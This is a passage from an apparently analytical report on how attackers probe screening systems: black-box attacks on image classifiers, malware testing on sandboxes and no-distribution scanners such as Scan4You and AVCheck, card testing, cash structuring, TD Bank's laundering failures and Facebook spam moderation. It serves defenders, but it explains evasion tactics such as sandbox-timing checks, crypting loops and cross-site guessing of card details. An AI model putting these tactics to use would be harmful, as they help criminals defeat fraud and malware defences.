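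Fields where adversaries probe slowly are harder to protect. If a launderer tries one transfer a month and the bank empties its store of recorded transfers every day, the store will never hold two of the launderer's attempts at once. Li, Zhang and colleagues empty their store every 24 hours and acknowledge that long-running attacks might escape detection as a result.

Storing more fingerprints gives each legitimate input more chances to match one by accident, and keeping customers' data longer raises privacy concerns. Storage itself is a smaller obstacle. Chen and colleagues estimated that keeping 100 hours of fingerprints for the busiest possible customer of a commercial image service would cost 14 cents a month.

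A store of past queries cannot detect rehearsal on a surrogate model, because the screener sees only the finished item. Chen and colleagues proposed combining their defence with a classifier trained on pictures that had fooled other models. In one test, this training cut the classifier's error rate on rehearsed pictures from 74% to 14%, but nearly doubled it on ordinary pictures, from 7.8% to 14.6%. Honest users would face these extra errors even if nobody was attacking.

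Attackers can also rehearse first and then complete the attack with a few probes. Li, Shan and colleagues simulated very efficient attacks by keeping only 10 probes from each recorded attack. Blacklight still detected all of the shortened attacks of one type, but only 31% of those of another.

### Hiding or falsifying the score

A screener that gives out scores can hide them, round them or add random errors. Li, Shan and colleagues' figures for undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers give an idea of how much this helps. NES typically needed 1,961 probes when it could see scores and 6,447 when it could not. But HopSkipJump, which never uses scores, needed only 957, not many more than the 760 of the fastest attack that did use them. (The two attacks measured changes to the picture differently, so the comparison is rough.)

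Hiding the score therefore defeats some methods but leaves attackers with others that are nearly as fast. Its effect doesn't depend on how many accounts they use or how slowly they work. It may make it harder to train a surrogate model on the screener's answers, but not on stolen or public data. Most honest users lose little, although a merchant who uses scores to decide which payments to review would lose useful detail.

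Another option is to give suspected probers false answers. Li, Shan and colleagues decided against it because it takes more computing and record-keeping, and because the screener might accidentally give an attacker a correct answer. Feng and colleagues add that an attacker might recognise random answers from their overall pattern. A random answer could also let an attack succeed, if the screener labelled an unaltered explicit photo as harmless.

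These are arguments rather than experimental results, but they apply more strongly to payments, where a false approval lets the thief take the money. A bank can safely give a false response only by declining a payment it would otherwise have approved. Platforms have more options because they can hide a post from everyone but its author.

False answers also harm honest users whose inputs match by accident. These users could try again or complain if the screener openly rejected their picture, but they may never find out that an answer was false. The screener also has to detect a probe before it can answer falsely, so spaced-out probes, slow probing and offline rehearsal get around this defence for the same reasons as before.

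### Changing the classifier regularly

Moving the decision boundary makes earlier answers less useful to a prober, even one the screener never identifies. In *Detecting Fraud in Adversarial Environments*, Mead, Lewris and colleagues tested this at the University of Virginia with a simulated card thief. The thief pays $50 for each stolen card, then chooses between small payments worth $5 and large ones worth $50. The card stops working after the first decline or after five payments. A learning program plays the thief and uses the results from earlier cards to choose the payments on the next.

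The researchers trained the fraud classifier on real card payments, but it used only three features: the number of small payments so far, the number of large ones, and the size of the current payment. Given one fraudulent and one genuine payment, the classifier rated the fraudulent one as riskier only 64% of the time.

With a fixed threshold, the thief soon found the most profitable sequence of payments and kept using it. When the researchers changed the threshold at random every 64 cards, the thief captured a smaller share of the available money. Changes every 32 and every 16 cards reduced the share further, but even more frequent changes brought no clear benefit.

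A bank that moved to a more lenient threshold could lose more money even if the thief took a smaller share of the maximum possible, because that maximum depends on the threshold. Mead and colleagues also did not measure how many honest payments the changes would stop. If a bank has already chosen the threshold that best balances fraud against false alarms, every move away from it worsens that balance, much as switching at random to a less accurate classifier reduces accuracy. The results come from only ten trials of a very simple model, so the figure of 16 cards is not a guide for real banks.

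The experiment suggests that a bank should time updates to its model by the number of probes rather than on a fixed schedule. A fraud ring that tests 300 cards in a day could learn a lot about a model that the bank updates every night. Updates are most effective against slow probing, which stateful defences are weak against.

Regularly changing a detector may do little against attackers who rehearse offline. In Carminati and colleagues' study, most of the rehearsed frauds succeeded even though the thief had practised on records about two years older than those used to train the detectors. Training a detector on newer data therefore does not by itself make an attacker's old surrogate useless.

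## How malware authors test against antivirus products

A malware author can test a file privately against one antivirus product, but the thousands of strangers who receive it will be using dozens of different products, and the author wants to get past all of them. Some websites scan a file with many products at once. Records from these websites and two criminal investigations into such sites make this the best-documented case of criminals testing against screening systems before an attack.

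### Authors who tested in public

In *Needles in a Haystack* (2015), Graziano, Canali and colleagues searched the records of Anubis, a free public sandbox. A sandbox runs a program in isolation and reports what it does, which helps security researchers study suspicious files. A malware author can use one to check that a new program raises no alarm, or to learn how the program can recognise the sandbox and shut down before doing anything suspicious.

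The researchers looked for files that someone had uploaded individually and nobody had yet seen in circulation. They compared the upload dates with records from the antivirus company Symantec and from VirusTotal, a public site that ran files through more than 50 antivirus engines (the part of a product that detects malware). This left fewer than one in 250 of the submissions that Anubis received between 2006 and 2013.

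| Filtering step | Submissions left |
|---|---|
| All submissions | 32,294,094 |
| Remove bulk uploads, mostly from security firms and researchers | 6,660,022 |
| Remove files that had already arrived in a bulk upload | 522,699 |
| Remove files already known to Symantec | 420,750 |
| Remove files already known to VirusTotal | 214,321 |
| Remove corrupted files and files of the wrong type | 184,548 |
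| Remove packed files, whose code is compressed or disguised | 121,856 |

A new file is weak evidence by itself, because some malware changes slightly with every copy. Graziano and colleagues therefore looked for successive versions of the same program. They grouped files that were at least 70% similar and arrived within a week of each other. They then linked overlapping groups so that one project could span months. This produced 5,972 groups, with an average of 4.5 files each.

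An expert then examined 157 groups by hand and judged that 66 showed an author developing a program. The researchers used these examples to train a classifier. The most useful clues included small changes to the code, similar file names, when the author built the program, and whether the program tried to connect to the uploader's own network.

In one group, a malware author uploaded three versions in 15 minutes, each less than a minute after building it. The second version added a check on how long certain operations took, because the Anubis sandbox ran them more slowly than an ordinary computer. In the sandbox, that version quit after five seconds. The author then used the sandbox's reports to adjust the check's threshold, which was the only change in the third version.

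The classifier flagged 3,038 groups as probable development work. Its false alarm rate was 3.7% in one test and 11.1% in another, so roughly 110 to 340 of the flagged groups would be mistakes. Antivirus products later identified malware in 1,474 of the groups, including 1,082 with trojans, which are malicious programs that pose as harmless ones. Many of the other groups held small programs that only collected information about the sandbox and sent it out. Such information can be useful elsewhere, because *SandPrint* showed that characteristics learned from public sandboxes also help a program recognise the sandboxes inside commercial security products.

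The true number of authors who tested on Anubis could be much higher. The researchers left out packed files because they could not easily check the results, although packing is a common way to disguise malware. They also missed anyone who uploaded a single version or had tried VirusTotal first.

Symantec later detected 228 of the files on customers' computers, on average 135 days after their upload to Anubis. That average includes any time the author waited before releasing the malware, so it doesn't measure how long testing kept it hidden.

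Graziano and colleagues also searched all the submissions for 1,271 files from 12 well-known hacking campaigns. For every campaign, Anubis had received at least one file before the public learned of the attacks. The gap ranged from one month for Stuxnet to 44 months for Regin, with a median of 13 months.

All the files in these early uploads were already in circulation, and several came from large US universities, whose monitoring systems had probably collected them automatically, so the uploads don't show that the attackers were testing. They also don't show that antivirus products missed the files for months. In a later post for Cisco, Graziano explained that security companies usually detect a threat within hours, but that they had labelled these files wrongly and had not connected them to the campaigns.

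### Why criminals pay for a private scanner

Public scanning sites are a poor place for malware authors to test their files because the sites share them with antivirus companies. Suppose an author needs 100 attempts to produce a version that no product detects. If the companies receive the first 99, their analysts can look for what those versions have in common and may be able to detect the hundredth before the author releases it. The author may then lose the work that went into the file.

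"No-distribution" scanners avoid this problem. They run the same antivirus products, but their operators promise not to share the files and try to stop the products from reporting back to their makers. Recorded Future's *Uncover Unseen Malware Samples With No Distribute Scanners* (2018) examined files whose scan results criminals had shared on forums and dark web markets between January and May 2018. Of these files, 75% had never appeared on ordinary scanning sites, and about another 11% had appeared there only after appearing on a no-distribution scanner.

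The 75% figure probably overstates how much malware stayed hidden. Recorded Future, a security company, identified files by a code that changes whenever any part of the file does. Criminals often use kits that build a new file for each customer or server, so an antivirus company might already have known about a nearly identical file. The sample also included only files whose scan results someone had chosen to share, often to advertise the malware.

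In December 2017, a seller of software that secretly mines cryptocurrency posted an advertisement with results from two private scanners, which together covered more antivirus products than either did alone. No ordinary scanning site received a related file until April 2018, almost four months later.

### The rise and fall of Scan4You

Scan4You opened in 2009 and became one of the largest no-distribution scanners. According to Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* (2018), it checked files against more than 35 antivirus engines. Customers could pay 15 cents for a single scan or $30 a month for 100,000. They could also connect their own software to the service to test new versions automatically. Smaller sites resold its scans, some to German or Spanish speakers.

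The antivirus company Trend Micro came across the service in 2012 while studying a group that spread malware through hacked advertising systems. Minutes before the group began using a new web address, computers in Latvia queried Trend Micro's servers to check whether the company already blocked it. The same computers checked many other malicious addresses, including some that Trend Micro had not seen before.

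When a check runs on an antivirus maker's servers, the maker can record every probe. The testing service Scan4You promised its customers anonymity and usually kept their files from Trend Micro. But Trend Micro rated web addresses on its own servers, so Scan4You had to send the company each address it checked. Trend Micro began sharing information with the FBI in 2014 and logged the requests until May 2017.

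Trend Micro estimated that Scan4You earned about $15,000 a month in 2013, equal to 500 of its $30 plans, and thought the income might later have doubled or tripled. However, Trend Micro's own logs show fewer checks of web addresses from late 2013 until about April 2016. The business took a lot of work for that money because the operators had to keep about 40 antivirus products up to date and stop them from reporting back to their vendors.

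In *United States v. Ruslans Bondars* (2020), an appeals court ruling, Judge Diaz wrote that Scan4You's operators, Ruslans Bondars and his childhood friend Jurijs Martisevs, had also used it to develop malware.

Scan4You had at least thousands of users, according to the US Department of Justice's announcement of Bondars's sentence, *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* (2018). It describes two of them:

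- One tested malware that thieves then used to steal about 40 million card numbers from shops across the United States. The theft cost one retailer about $292 million.
- Another was the developer of Citadel, who built Scan4You's checks into a kit for making malware. Citadel infected more than 11 million computers and led to over $500 million in fraud losses.

The sentencing court put the total loss at $20.5 billion. None of these figures measures the damage the testing itself caused, because some of the malware would have worked without it.

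The FBI's investigation led to the arrest of both men in May 2017. Bondars went to trial and was sentenced to 14 years in prison in 2018. Martisevs pleaded guilty and in 2019 was sentenced to six and a half years and ordered to pay about $8.8 million in restitution, his lawyer told the Russian news agency TASS. Bondars argued on appeal that he had built a legitimate service and had never communicated with its customers. The court upheld his conviction, citing Martisevs's testimony, advertisements on hacking forums and messages in which the two men discussed hiding what they were doing.

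Prosecutors had an operator's testimony and private messages, which are better evidence of intent than the Anubis records. Graziano and colleagues had to infer from upload patterns that an author was testing. But prosecutors choose cases involving great harm, so the two customers they described are unlikely to be typical.

### AVCheck and its replacements

On 27 May 2025, US, Dutch and Finnish authorities took down AVCheck, another large no-distribution scanner, along with related sites that sold "crypting". The US announcement, *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), explains that crypting software disguises malware so that antivirus products are less likely to detect it. Criminals use the two services together, disguising a file, scanning it, and disguising it again if too many products still detect it.

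Investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites were selling. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* (2025) reports from court filings that the Ryuk ransomware group used one of the sites, Cryptor.biz. The FBI connected the same site to at least 37 other investigations. These links show how widely criminals used Cryptor.biz, but not how many customers AVCheck had.

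The Dutch police also tried to deter users with a fake AVCheck login page that warned anyone who attempted to sign in, according to Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* (2025). They gathered evidence on the site's administrators and users. TechNadu's *Operation Endgame* (2025) reports that the police seized a database of usernames, email addresses and payment details.

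In January 2026, Dutch police arrested a 33-year-old man at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport on suspicion of running AVCheck. He had moved to the United Arab Emirates around the time of the takedown, according to SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands*.

Other scanners were already available. The security company eSentire saw criminals move to alternatives after the seizure and listed five in active use. One had advertised on a hacking forum less than two weeks before AVCheck closed. eSentire didn't report how many of AVCheck's customers moved or how many gave up testing.

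After Scan4You closed, Trend Micro tracked how many web addresses customers were checking through VirusCheckMate, Scan4You's main remaining rival. The number stayed fairly flat through May and June 2017, and Trend Micro concluded that most of Scan4You's users seemed to have stopped using such services altogether. But Trend Micro couldn't see customers who tested only files, moved to a scanner that didn't contact Trend Micro's servers, or waited longer than two months. The evidence suggests only that there was no immediate rush to VirusCheckMate.

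### Sharing the cost of probing

A private scanner makes each probe cheap. On a fully used Scan4You monthly plan, 1,000 scans cost 30 cents, compared with $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 probes for commercial image classifiers. 100 attempts would cost a malware author 3 cents at that rate, or $15 at the single-scan price.

A malware author working alone would have to install dozens of antivirus products, keep them updated and stop them from reporting back to their vendors. If this cost $3,000 a month (an invented figure), 500 customers sharing one scanner could cover it for $6 a month each. Someone with one small piece of malware could then afford to test it as thoroughly as a large gang does.

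When a private scanner flags a file, the malware author loses almost nothing beyond the scan fee and can keep changing the file until it passes. In the Anubis cases, people revised their programs by hand, without the machine-learning programs used in laboratory attacks on malware classifiers.

Crypting services let criminals share both the cost and the results of probing. One developer can find a disguise that works and sell it to many customers, who may never need to test anything themselves. The Record reports prices from $15 to $1,000. Sellers use scan results as proof of quality. eSentire found one advertising that only one of 40 antivirus engines had detected its disguised file. In *Cybercrime Monitor Netherlands 2026*, the Netherlands Public Prosecution Service and the Dutch police describe this kind of specialisation as a "criminal supply chain" behind almost every attack.

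Customers of a shared scanner face a different risk, because they have to trust its operator. Scan4You sent customers' web addresses to Trend Micro for years, apparently without warning them, and police obtained AVCheck's customer records. This risk comes mostly from having an account, which may hold a customer's name and payment details, so each extra scan adds little to it.

Some experienced groups avoid the risk by building their own scanners. Trend Micro found that Rove Digital, an Estonian gang that made money from fake clicks on advertisements, had one in 2009. Closing a public service would therefore probably hurt newcomers and small operators most.

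Malware that passes every test on a private scanner may still fail against real victims. An antivirus product that cannot contact its maker may miss a file that the same product would catch on a customer's computer. The makers also keep updating their products, so a file that passes now may be detected later.

### What seizures can show about attacks

Seizing a scanner can provide good evidence about who was testing, because customer records, messages and undercover purchases can connect it to particular malware, as they did for Citadel and Ryuk. The evidence about how many attacks a seizure prevented is much weaker. The Dutch police said that taking AVCheck offline "prevents victims", which is plausible, but nobody can count the attacks that would otherwise have happened.

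A fall in infections after May 2025 would not prove that the AVCheck seizure worked. The seizure was part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign that also took down services criminals used to break into victims' networks, and any of these actions could have caused the fall. Infections could also stay level for a while even if the seizure worked, because attackers could still use files they had already tested.

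A more informative measure would be how many antivirus products detect new malware on the day it appears, before and after a seizure. If criminals lost a useful place to test, more products should detect their new files afterward. A temporary rise would suggest that they had found a replacement. Any rise may well be short, because many no-distribution scanners don't last long, as Recorded Future noted in 2018, and their customers are used to switching.

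## How card thieves and money launderers test payment controls

Unlike malware authors, who can test a file without their future targets noticing, card thieves have to run every test through the live payment system, because only the bank that issued a stolen card can confirm that it still works. Money launderers also have to test with real money at real banks, and they usually learn much less from each attempt than card thieves do.

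### Finding out which stolen cards work

People who buy lists of stolen card details don't know which cards the banks have cancelled. To find out, they use a program to try each card on a merchant's website, a practice called card testing. The program either makes a tiny payment or saves the card to a customer account, which can trigger a zero-dollar check. The testers can then sell the working cards to other criminals, who use them for larger purchases.

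A successful test shows that the card is active and that the details the site checked are correct. It reveals little about the bank's fraud model, because a model that passes a $1 payment may still stop one for $900. A zero-dollar check also doesn't show whether the account has any money.

By testing stolen cards on a merchant's site, a thief may also learn how well the merchant screens payments. A site that accepts cards without the security code, or lets one visitor try 50 cards in a row, has weak controls, and the thief can test the rest of the stolen cards there. If the site suddenly refuses every card, it has probably started to limit attempts.

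A thief loses little when a test fails, because many of the cards that fail were already useless, though a suspicious-looking test can lead a bank to block a working card. The merchant pays a fee for each transaction, and more fees when cardholders dispute the charges. At a hypothetical five cents per attempt, testing 200,000 cards would cost the merchant $10,000. In *How Stripe responded to a wave of card testing attacks*, Stripe warned that small merchants can go bankrupt within hours.

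Stripe sells protection against card testing and has published figures on it. At the peak of a wave between February and August 2022, it blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. It reported that attempts had risen more than 100-fold since 2019, though some of that may reflect growth in Stripe's own business. The company responded by limiting how many requests its system would process in a short period. It also cut the time to launch an improved model from a day or two to an hour. By its own count, half as many attacks then got through, and the false alarm rate did not rise.

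In 2025, Stripe announced a new model trained on tens of billions of transactions, which increased its detection rate for card testing attacks on large businesses by 64%. The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, an interview with Stripe's Emily Sands, says the rate rose from 59% to 97%, so the share of attacks that Stripe missed fell from 41% to 3%. The model uses the recent activity of the buyer, card, device and merchant, which should help it recognise a series of tests even if each payment looks harmless.

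These figures are Stripe's measurements of its own product. Stripe noted in 2022 that card networks don't tell it which payments were tests, so it had to develop its own way to label them. If the 2025 figures rely on similar labels, an attack that Stripe failed to label would not count as a miss. The detection rates also don't show how many legitimate payments the model blocks.

Figures like these count attempts and cannot show what the thieves wanted to learn. Lunghi and colleagues described brute-force probing of fraud models as a possibility, not a documented case. The evidence that thieves test whether cards work is much stronger than the evidence that they map fraud models.

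### Guessing card details across many websites

A thief who has only a card's number may be able to use merchants' websites to guess the other details. Ali, Arief and colleagues tested this with their own cards in *Does The Online Card Payment Landscape Unwittingly Facilitate Fraud?* (2017). They examined 389 of the 400 most popular commercial websites and found that the sites differed in what they checked.

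| What the site checked besides the card number | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| Expiry date | 26 |
| Expiry date and three-digit security code | 291 |
| Expiry date, security code and address | 25 |
| 3D Secure, an extra check run by the card's bank | 47 |

Some sites asked only for the expiry date, so a thief could guess it separately from the security code. Cards are typically valid for up to 60 months, so finding the date took at most 60 guesses. There are 1,000 possible codes, so finding the code on another site took at most 1,000 more, for a total of at most 1,060. If every site had asked for both together, a thief could have needed as many as 60,000 guesses.

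Most sites limited wrong guesses, usually to between six and ten, but each site counted only the guesses made there. Even if the 291 sites in the second row had allowed five guesses each, together they would have allowed 1,455, enough to try every possible security code.

The researchers found the expiry date and security code of every Visa card they tested, making more than 11,000 guesses at security codes without meeting any central limit. Mastercard's network detected the attack within ten attempts, even when the researchers spread them over several websites. Nine guesses at a three-digit code succeed less than 1% of the time. The result depended on the card network, not the issuing bank.

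Each website counted only the attempts made on its own site, so its limit had the same weakness as a stateful defence that keeps a separate store for each account. Mastercard compared attempts across all the websites.

Visa objected that the study did not account for its other fraud prevention systems, according to Threatpost. Ali replied that the research showed how advanced attackers could exploit Visa's several layers of protection. The experiment was small, with seven Visa cards, and the networks may have changed their systems since. It showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often criminals used it.

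The researchers warned 36 of the affected sites. Four weeks later, 28 had changed nothing. The other eight had made these changes:

| Change | Sites | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Added an address check | 2 | Gave attackers a place to guess the address |
| Slowed down after several wrong guesses | 2 | Made guessing slower on that site |
| Limited guesses per card | 1 | Cut the limit from unlimited to 100 a day |
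| Limited guesses per internet address | 3 | Allowed five or ten a day |

None of these changes could stop the attack, because a thief could still guess on other sites. Adding an address check might have protected the site but weakened the whole payment system.

3D Secure stops the attack on sites that use it, because the card's bank sees every attempt. But it can drive away honest customers. Ali and colleagues cite figures from the payment company Adyen in which up to 43% of US customers abandoned their purchase at the 3D Secure login screen. A merchant that adopted it would have borne those lost sales alone, while thieves could have kept guessing on other sites.

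### A limit that everyone knows

Unlike card thieves, who had to discover each website's limits, money launderers can look up one of the most important limits they face. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Some customers try to avoid these reports by splitting up their deposits, which is called structuring. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting Structuring* gives the example of someone who deposits $9,900 on several days. Structuring has itself been a crime since 1986.

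Staying below $10,000 doesn't make a deposit safe. According to *What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024), banks' algorithms can easily spot structuring from the size and frequency of deposits, even when a customer uses several branches. Mixing criminal cash with the takings of a genuine business is harder to detect. Banks also generally set their own alert limits below $10,000 and keep them secret, as Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer (2023) explain in *Searching for Smurfs*. (Smurfing is another name for structuring.)

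Economists can detect responses to a limit by looking for bunching, an unusual number of transactions just below it. Suppose the number of trades on an exchange normally falls smoothly as the amounts rise, so a researcher expects 100 trades between $950 and $999 and 95 between $1,000 and $1,049. If the actual counts are 140 and 60, some customers have probably reduced their trades to stay under a $1,000 limit.

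In *How strong are international standards in practice?*, Nershi (2025) looked for this pattern in cryptocurrency trading. In 2019 the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, recommended that exchanges verify a customer's identity for transactions of at least $1,000 or €1,000. Some countries adopted that threshold, while others required exchanges to verify every customer.

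Nershi examined 150 million trades made over two months in 2020 on 66 exchanges in 12 countries. Trades bunched below the limit on exchanges in countries that had adopted it. They did not bunch where exchanges had to verify everyone, or in FATF member countries that had not yet put the recommendations into force.

The change in trading after the British Virgin Islands introduced the limit supports the same explanation. Trades $10 and $50 below the limit became more common on exchanges there but not on unregulated exchanges. Trades did not bunch this way below other amounts, so a general preference for certain numbers probably doesn't explain the result.

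Such bunching is good evidence that people adjust to a rule they know, but it doesn't show that they can discover a secret one, because the $1,000 rule was public. Nor does it prove that the customers were criminals, since some may have wanted privacy. But verification was free and customers needed it only once, so inconvenience alone is unlikely to explain why so many avoided it.

A change in the US cash-reporting limit would allow a similar test at banks. In October 2025, senators proposed raising it to $30,000, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds* (2025). If customers now keep deposits just under $10,000 because of the reporting rule, a higher limit should make such deposits less common. Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026) reported in July that the $10,000 limit still applied but that Treasury officials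 might take steps to raise it.

### Looking for knowledge of a secret limit

Jensen and colleagues used bunching to test whether launderers knew the secret alert limits at Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients. Jensen worked at the bank, which gave the researchers access to its limits and records. They studied two types of transaction, with about 50,000 and 250,000 transactions respectively in 2019. They kept the types secret to avoid helping criminals.

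The test had four steps:

1. Sort the transactions into groups by size.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the groups well away from the limit, and use it to predict how many transactions there should be near the limit.
3. Add any excess just below the limit to any shortfall just above it. A large total suggests that people are splitting transactions.
4. Repeat the calculation on 10,000 random resamples of the data to check that the total is reliably above zero.

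The researchers ran five versions of the test, varying the type of transaction and how far above the limit they looked for missing transactions. They found no reliable evidence of splitting in any version, though one came close, with an estimate of 0.12% of transactions and a lower confidence limit of −0.01%.

The bank later removed one of the two alert limits, which allowed a second test. If launderers had been keeping transactions below that limit, they should have stopped once it was gone. But transaction sizes in the month before the change did not differ significantly from those in the same month a year later.

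The researchers added splitting to simulated data to find out how much they could have detected. Every version of the test detected it when they split 0.5% of all transactions. At 0.1%, the test missed it in the smaller set, where they had replaced 49 transactions with 106 smaller ones, but two of the three versions detected it in the larger set.

The test may be less sensitive with real data. For the rarer type of transaction, one version of the test gave a total of −3.2%, meaning that the bank had fewer transactions just below the limit, or more just above it, than the curve predicted. In that version, splitting 0.5% of the simulated transactions raised the total by only about 1.5 percentage points, so an error of −3.2% could have hidden the splitting.

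The result is still some of the most direct evidence on whether launderers know a bank's hidden limits, but it covers only two limits at one bank in one country. It also can't show that nobody tried to find them, because a launderer who probed and failed would leave no bunching, and neither would one who stayed far below the limit to be safe. Even bunching would not have shown whether launderers had discovered the limit by probing or bought it from an employee. Jensen and colleagues were mainly worried about leaks, because bank employees in several countries had already helped launderers.

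### Finding a permissive bank

A launderer doesn't need to learn one bank's limits if another bank hardly checks. Some of the best evidence that launderers compare banks comes from the case against TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States. In 2024, TD admitted that it had willfully failed to maintain adequate controls against money laundering. The bank and its US parent company agreed to almost $1.9 billion in fines and forfeitures.

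The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD accepted as accurate, describes a launderer named Da Ying Sze, who pleaded guilty in 2022 in a scheme involving more than $653 million. Sze had tried to launder money through many financial institutions. He told investigators that TD had by far the most permissive policies, so he took most of the money there.

This is Sze's own account, and he may have had reasons to blame the bank. But the amounts are consistent with his account, since about $474 million, almost three quarters of the total, went through TD. The document doesn't describe his attempts at other banks, so it is unclear how many he tried or why he gave up on them.

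Sze succeeded largely without staying below a limit. He sometimes deposited more than $1 million in cash in a day, and TD reported hundreds of his transactions to FinCEN. But 564 of those reports, covering about $413 million, did not name him as the person who brought in the cash. He also gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep processing his transactions. He could see at the counter whether they would process a transaction, so he did not need to learn anything about the bank's software.

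Avoiding the cash report may also matter less than the law intends. Financial institutions filed about 21.5 million of these reports in 2025, according to a letter from US lawmakers that the law firm Orrick (2026) summarised. The letter also cited a 2024 finding by the Government Accountability Office that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4% of such reports.

A second network had accounts at several banks and moved money to Colombia by withdrawing it from cash machines there. About 70% of the money came out of TD accounts. TD had given the network up to 46 debit cards for a single account, though its policy allowed only 15. Some branches also accepted photocopied passports. TD charged lower fees than similar banks for foreign withdrawals, which gave the network a reason besides weak controls to prefer it.

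In September 2019, TD managers acknowledged that other banks had tightened their controls and that this was driving launderers to TD. Withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021. These totals may include withdrawals by honest customers, but the rise is consistent with launderers moving to the bank least likely to stop them.

Comparing banks takes far fewer probes than finding a threshold. A group that tries one account at each of ten banks may learn which ones ask for identification, question large deposits or close accounts quickly, without needing to know why.

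### Success without learning the rules

Launderers may complete many transactions without having worked out a bank's rules. Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD's automated system did not monitor 92% of the bank's transactions, which made up 74% of the money moved. Launderers who used an unmonitored type of transaction would have succeeded without learning anything about the limits on monitored types.

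Even some monitored transactions could hardly ever raise an alert. In 2020, TD began monitoring Zelle, a service for sending money between individuals, with two rules it had designed for wire transfers. The rules flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in 30 days, so customers could rarely exceed either threshold.

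A third network, which claimed to trade in jewelry, gold and diamonds, deposited more than $122 million in cash in its main TD account. The deposits triggered no automated alerts. TD had switched off a rule for large cash deposits by businesses in about 2011, intending to adjust it, and didn't switch it back on until late 2022. The rule would have produced about 161 alerts on this account. The launderers may have known about the gap, but they could have made the same deposits without knowing.

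Launderers can also bribe bank employees, which leaves them little need to probe the bank's controls. Five TD employees opened accounts for launderers in return for bribes of $50 to $2,500 per account. They also unblocked and replaced debit cards, and helped to open new accounts when the bank closed old ones.

Court records like these give an uneven picture of how launderers test banks. They cover launderers whom police caught, and prosecutors pursued TD because its controls were so weak. Launderers who tried strict banks and gave up rarely appear.

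Statistical studies cover more banks but provide less direct evidence of what launderers do. Gao and colleagues (2024) used suspicious activity reports, which banks file when they suspect a crime, to estimate how strict US banks were about reporting. They found that laxer reporting led to more crime nearby. Criminals may have chosen lax banks, but crime could also have risen because police received fewer useful reports.

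### Why launderers get poor feedback

Banks usually review transactions after the money has moved, and they must keep their reports of suspicious activity secret. A launderer therefore can't tell whether nobody checked a deposit, an analyst cleared it, or the bank reported it.

When the bank does act, the delay makes it hard for a launderer to work out why. Between 2018 and 2021, TD took almost four months on average to close a suspicious customer's accounts after deciding to. A launderer who made one deposit a week would have made about 17 more by then. Any deposit before the decision could have prompted it, as could a tip from the police or a complaint by a cashier.

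TD was slow partly because it was short of staff, so other banks may act faster. Its delays also gave launderers more time to move money, which was more valuable to them than information. Customers whom TD had decided to drop moved another $5.16 billion before it closed their accounts, including about $168 million through accounts linked to Sze's network and the Colombian one.

Closing an account did not necessarily stop a launderer. The Department of Justice's *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced Facilitating Money Laundering Fraud* describes an employee who knew that TD had closed other accounts linked to a launderer named Sze for suspicious activity. The employee still helped him launder almost $2 million through another person's account in February 2021. A launderer who can easily switch accounts may not need to learn why the last one was closed.

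Banks often don't explain why they close an account, but US regulators recently clarified that they can say more. In September, FinCEN and four other agencies issued the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026). According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FinCEN clarifies that banks may discuss fraud and account closures* (2026), banks may discuss the transactions that caused concern and explain some restrictions and closures, provided they don't disclose a suspicious activity report. The statement didn't change the law, and banks may still choose to explain very little. A launderer could use a fuller explanation to work out which transactions to change.

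## How spammers and scammers test platform moderation

Spammers can often learn within minutes whether a message got through by sending it to a second account and checking, whereas a launderer may wait months to find out what a bank has decided. Platforms therefore have to expect attackers to notice a block and try something else. In 2011, Facebook's engineers described how they tried to make it harder for attackers to detect a block and to adapt to it.

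### Facebook's cycle of attack and response

Stein and colleagues divided an attack into four phases. The attacker controls the first two and Facebook controls the last two.

| Phase | What is happening | What Facebook tried to do |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Spam is going out and Facebook hasn't noticed | Shorten it with user reports and searches for unusual activity |
| Detect | Facebook has noticed but is still preparing a response | Shorten it by releasing new rules and models faster |
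| Defense | The block works and the attacker hasn't noticed | Lengthen it by hiding the block |
| Mutate | The attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around | Lengthen it by relying on signals that are expensive to change |

When the attacker finds a way around the block, the cycle starts again. Probing happens mainly in the last two phases, when the attacker has to discover that messages have stopped arriving and then find a version that gets through.

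In one early campaign, phishers used stolen accounts to send messages with predictable subject lines to hundreds of friends at a time. Facebook filtered the messages by their text, so the phishers disguised it with punctuation, formatting code and images. Facebook then began detecting the messages by spam reports, the senders' IP addresses and the disguises, which forced the phishers to send through networks of hijacked computers. Facebook eventually defeated this attack, though similar ones continued.

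Another phishing attack shows why speed mattered. It began when a small set of accounts sent links to a page that asked for a Facebook password. The attackers used each stolen account to send more messages, and within a couple of hours the attack was growing exponentially. Facebook detected it in the eighth hour, and the volume fell as the company returned the stolen accounts to their owners. If the number of stolen accounts had doubled every hour (an invented rate), detecting the attack two hours sooner would have spared three quarters of the victims.

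### Hiding the block from the sender

Facebook lengthened the third phase mainly through silent enforcement, which made a blocked message look to its sender just like a delivered one.

A spammer with a second account can get around this by sending a message from one to the other. Stein and colleagues mention "subverting attack canaries" without defining the term. They probably meant interfering with the accounts or messages that attackers watch to see whether an attack still works.

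A scammer without a second account can check for blocked messages by counting clicks on a link. Suppose two in every 1,000 recipients normally click. Getting no clicks from 100 messages tells the scammer little, because that would happen 82% of the time even if every message arrived. After about 1,500 messages without a click, a block becomes the likely explanation, because chance alone would produce that result only 5% of the time.

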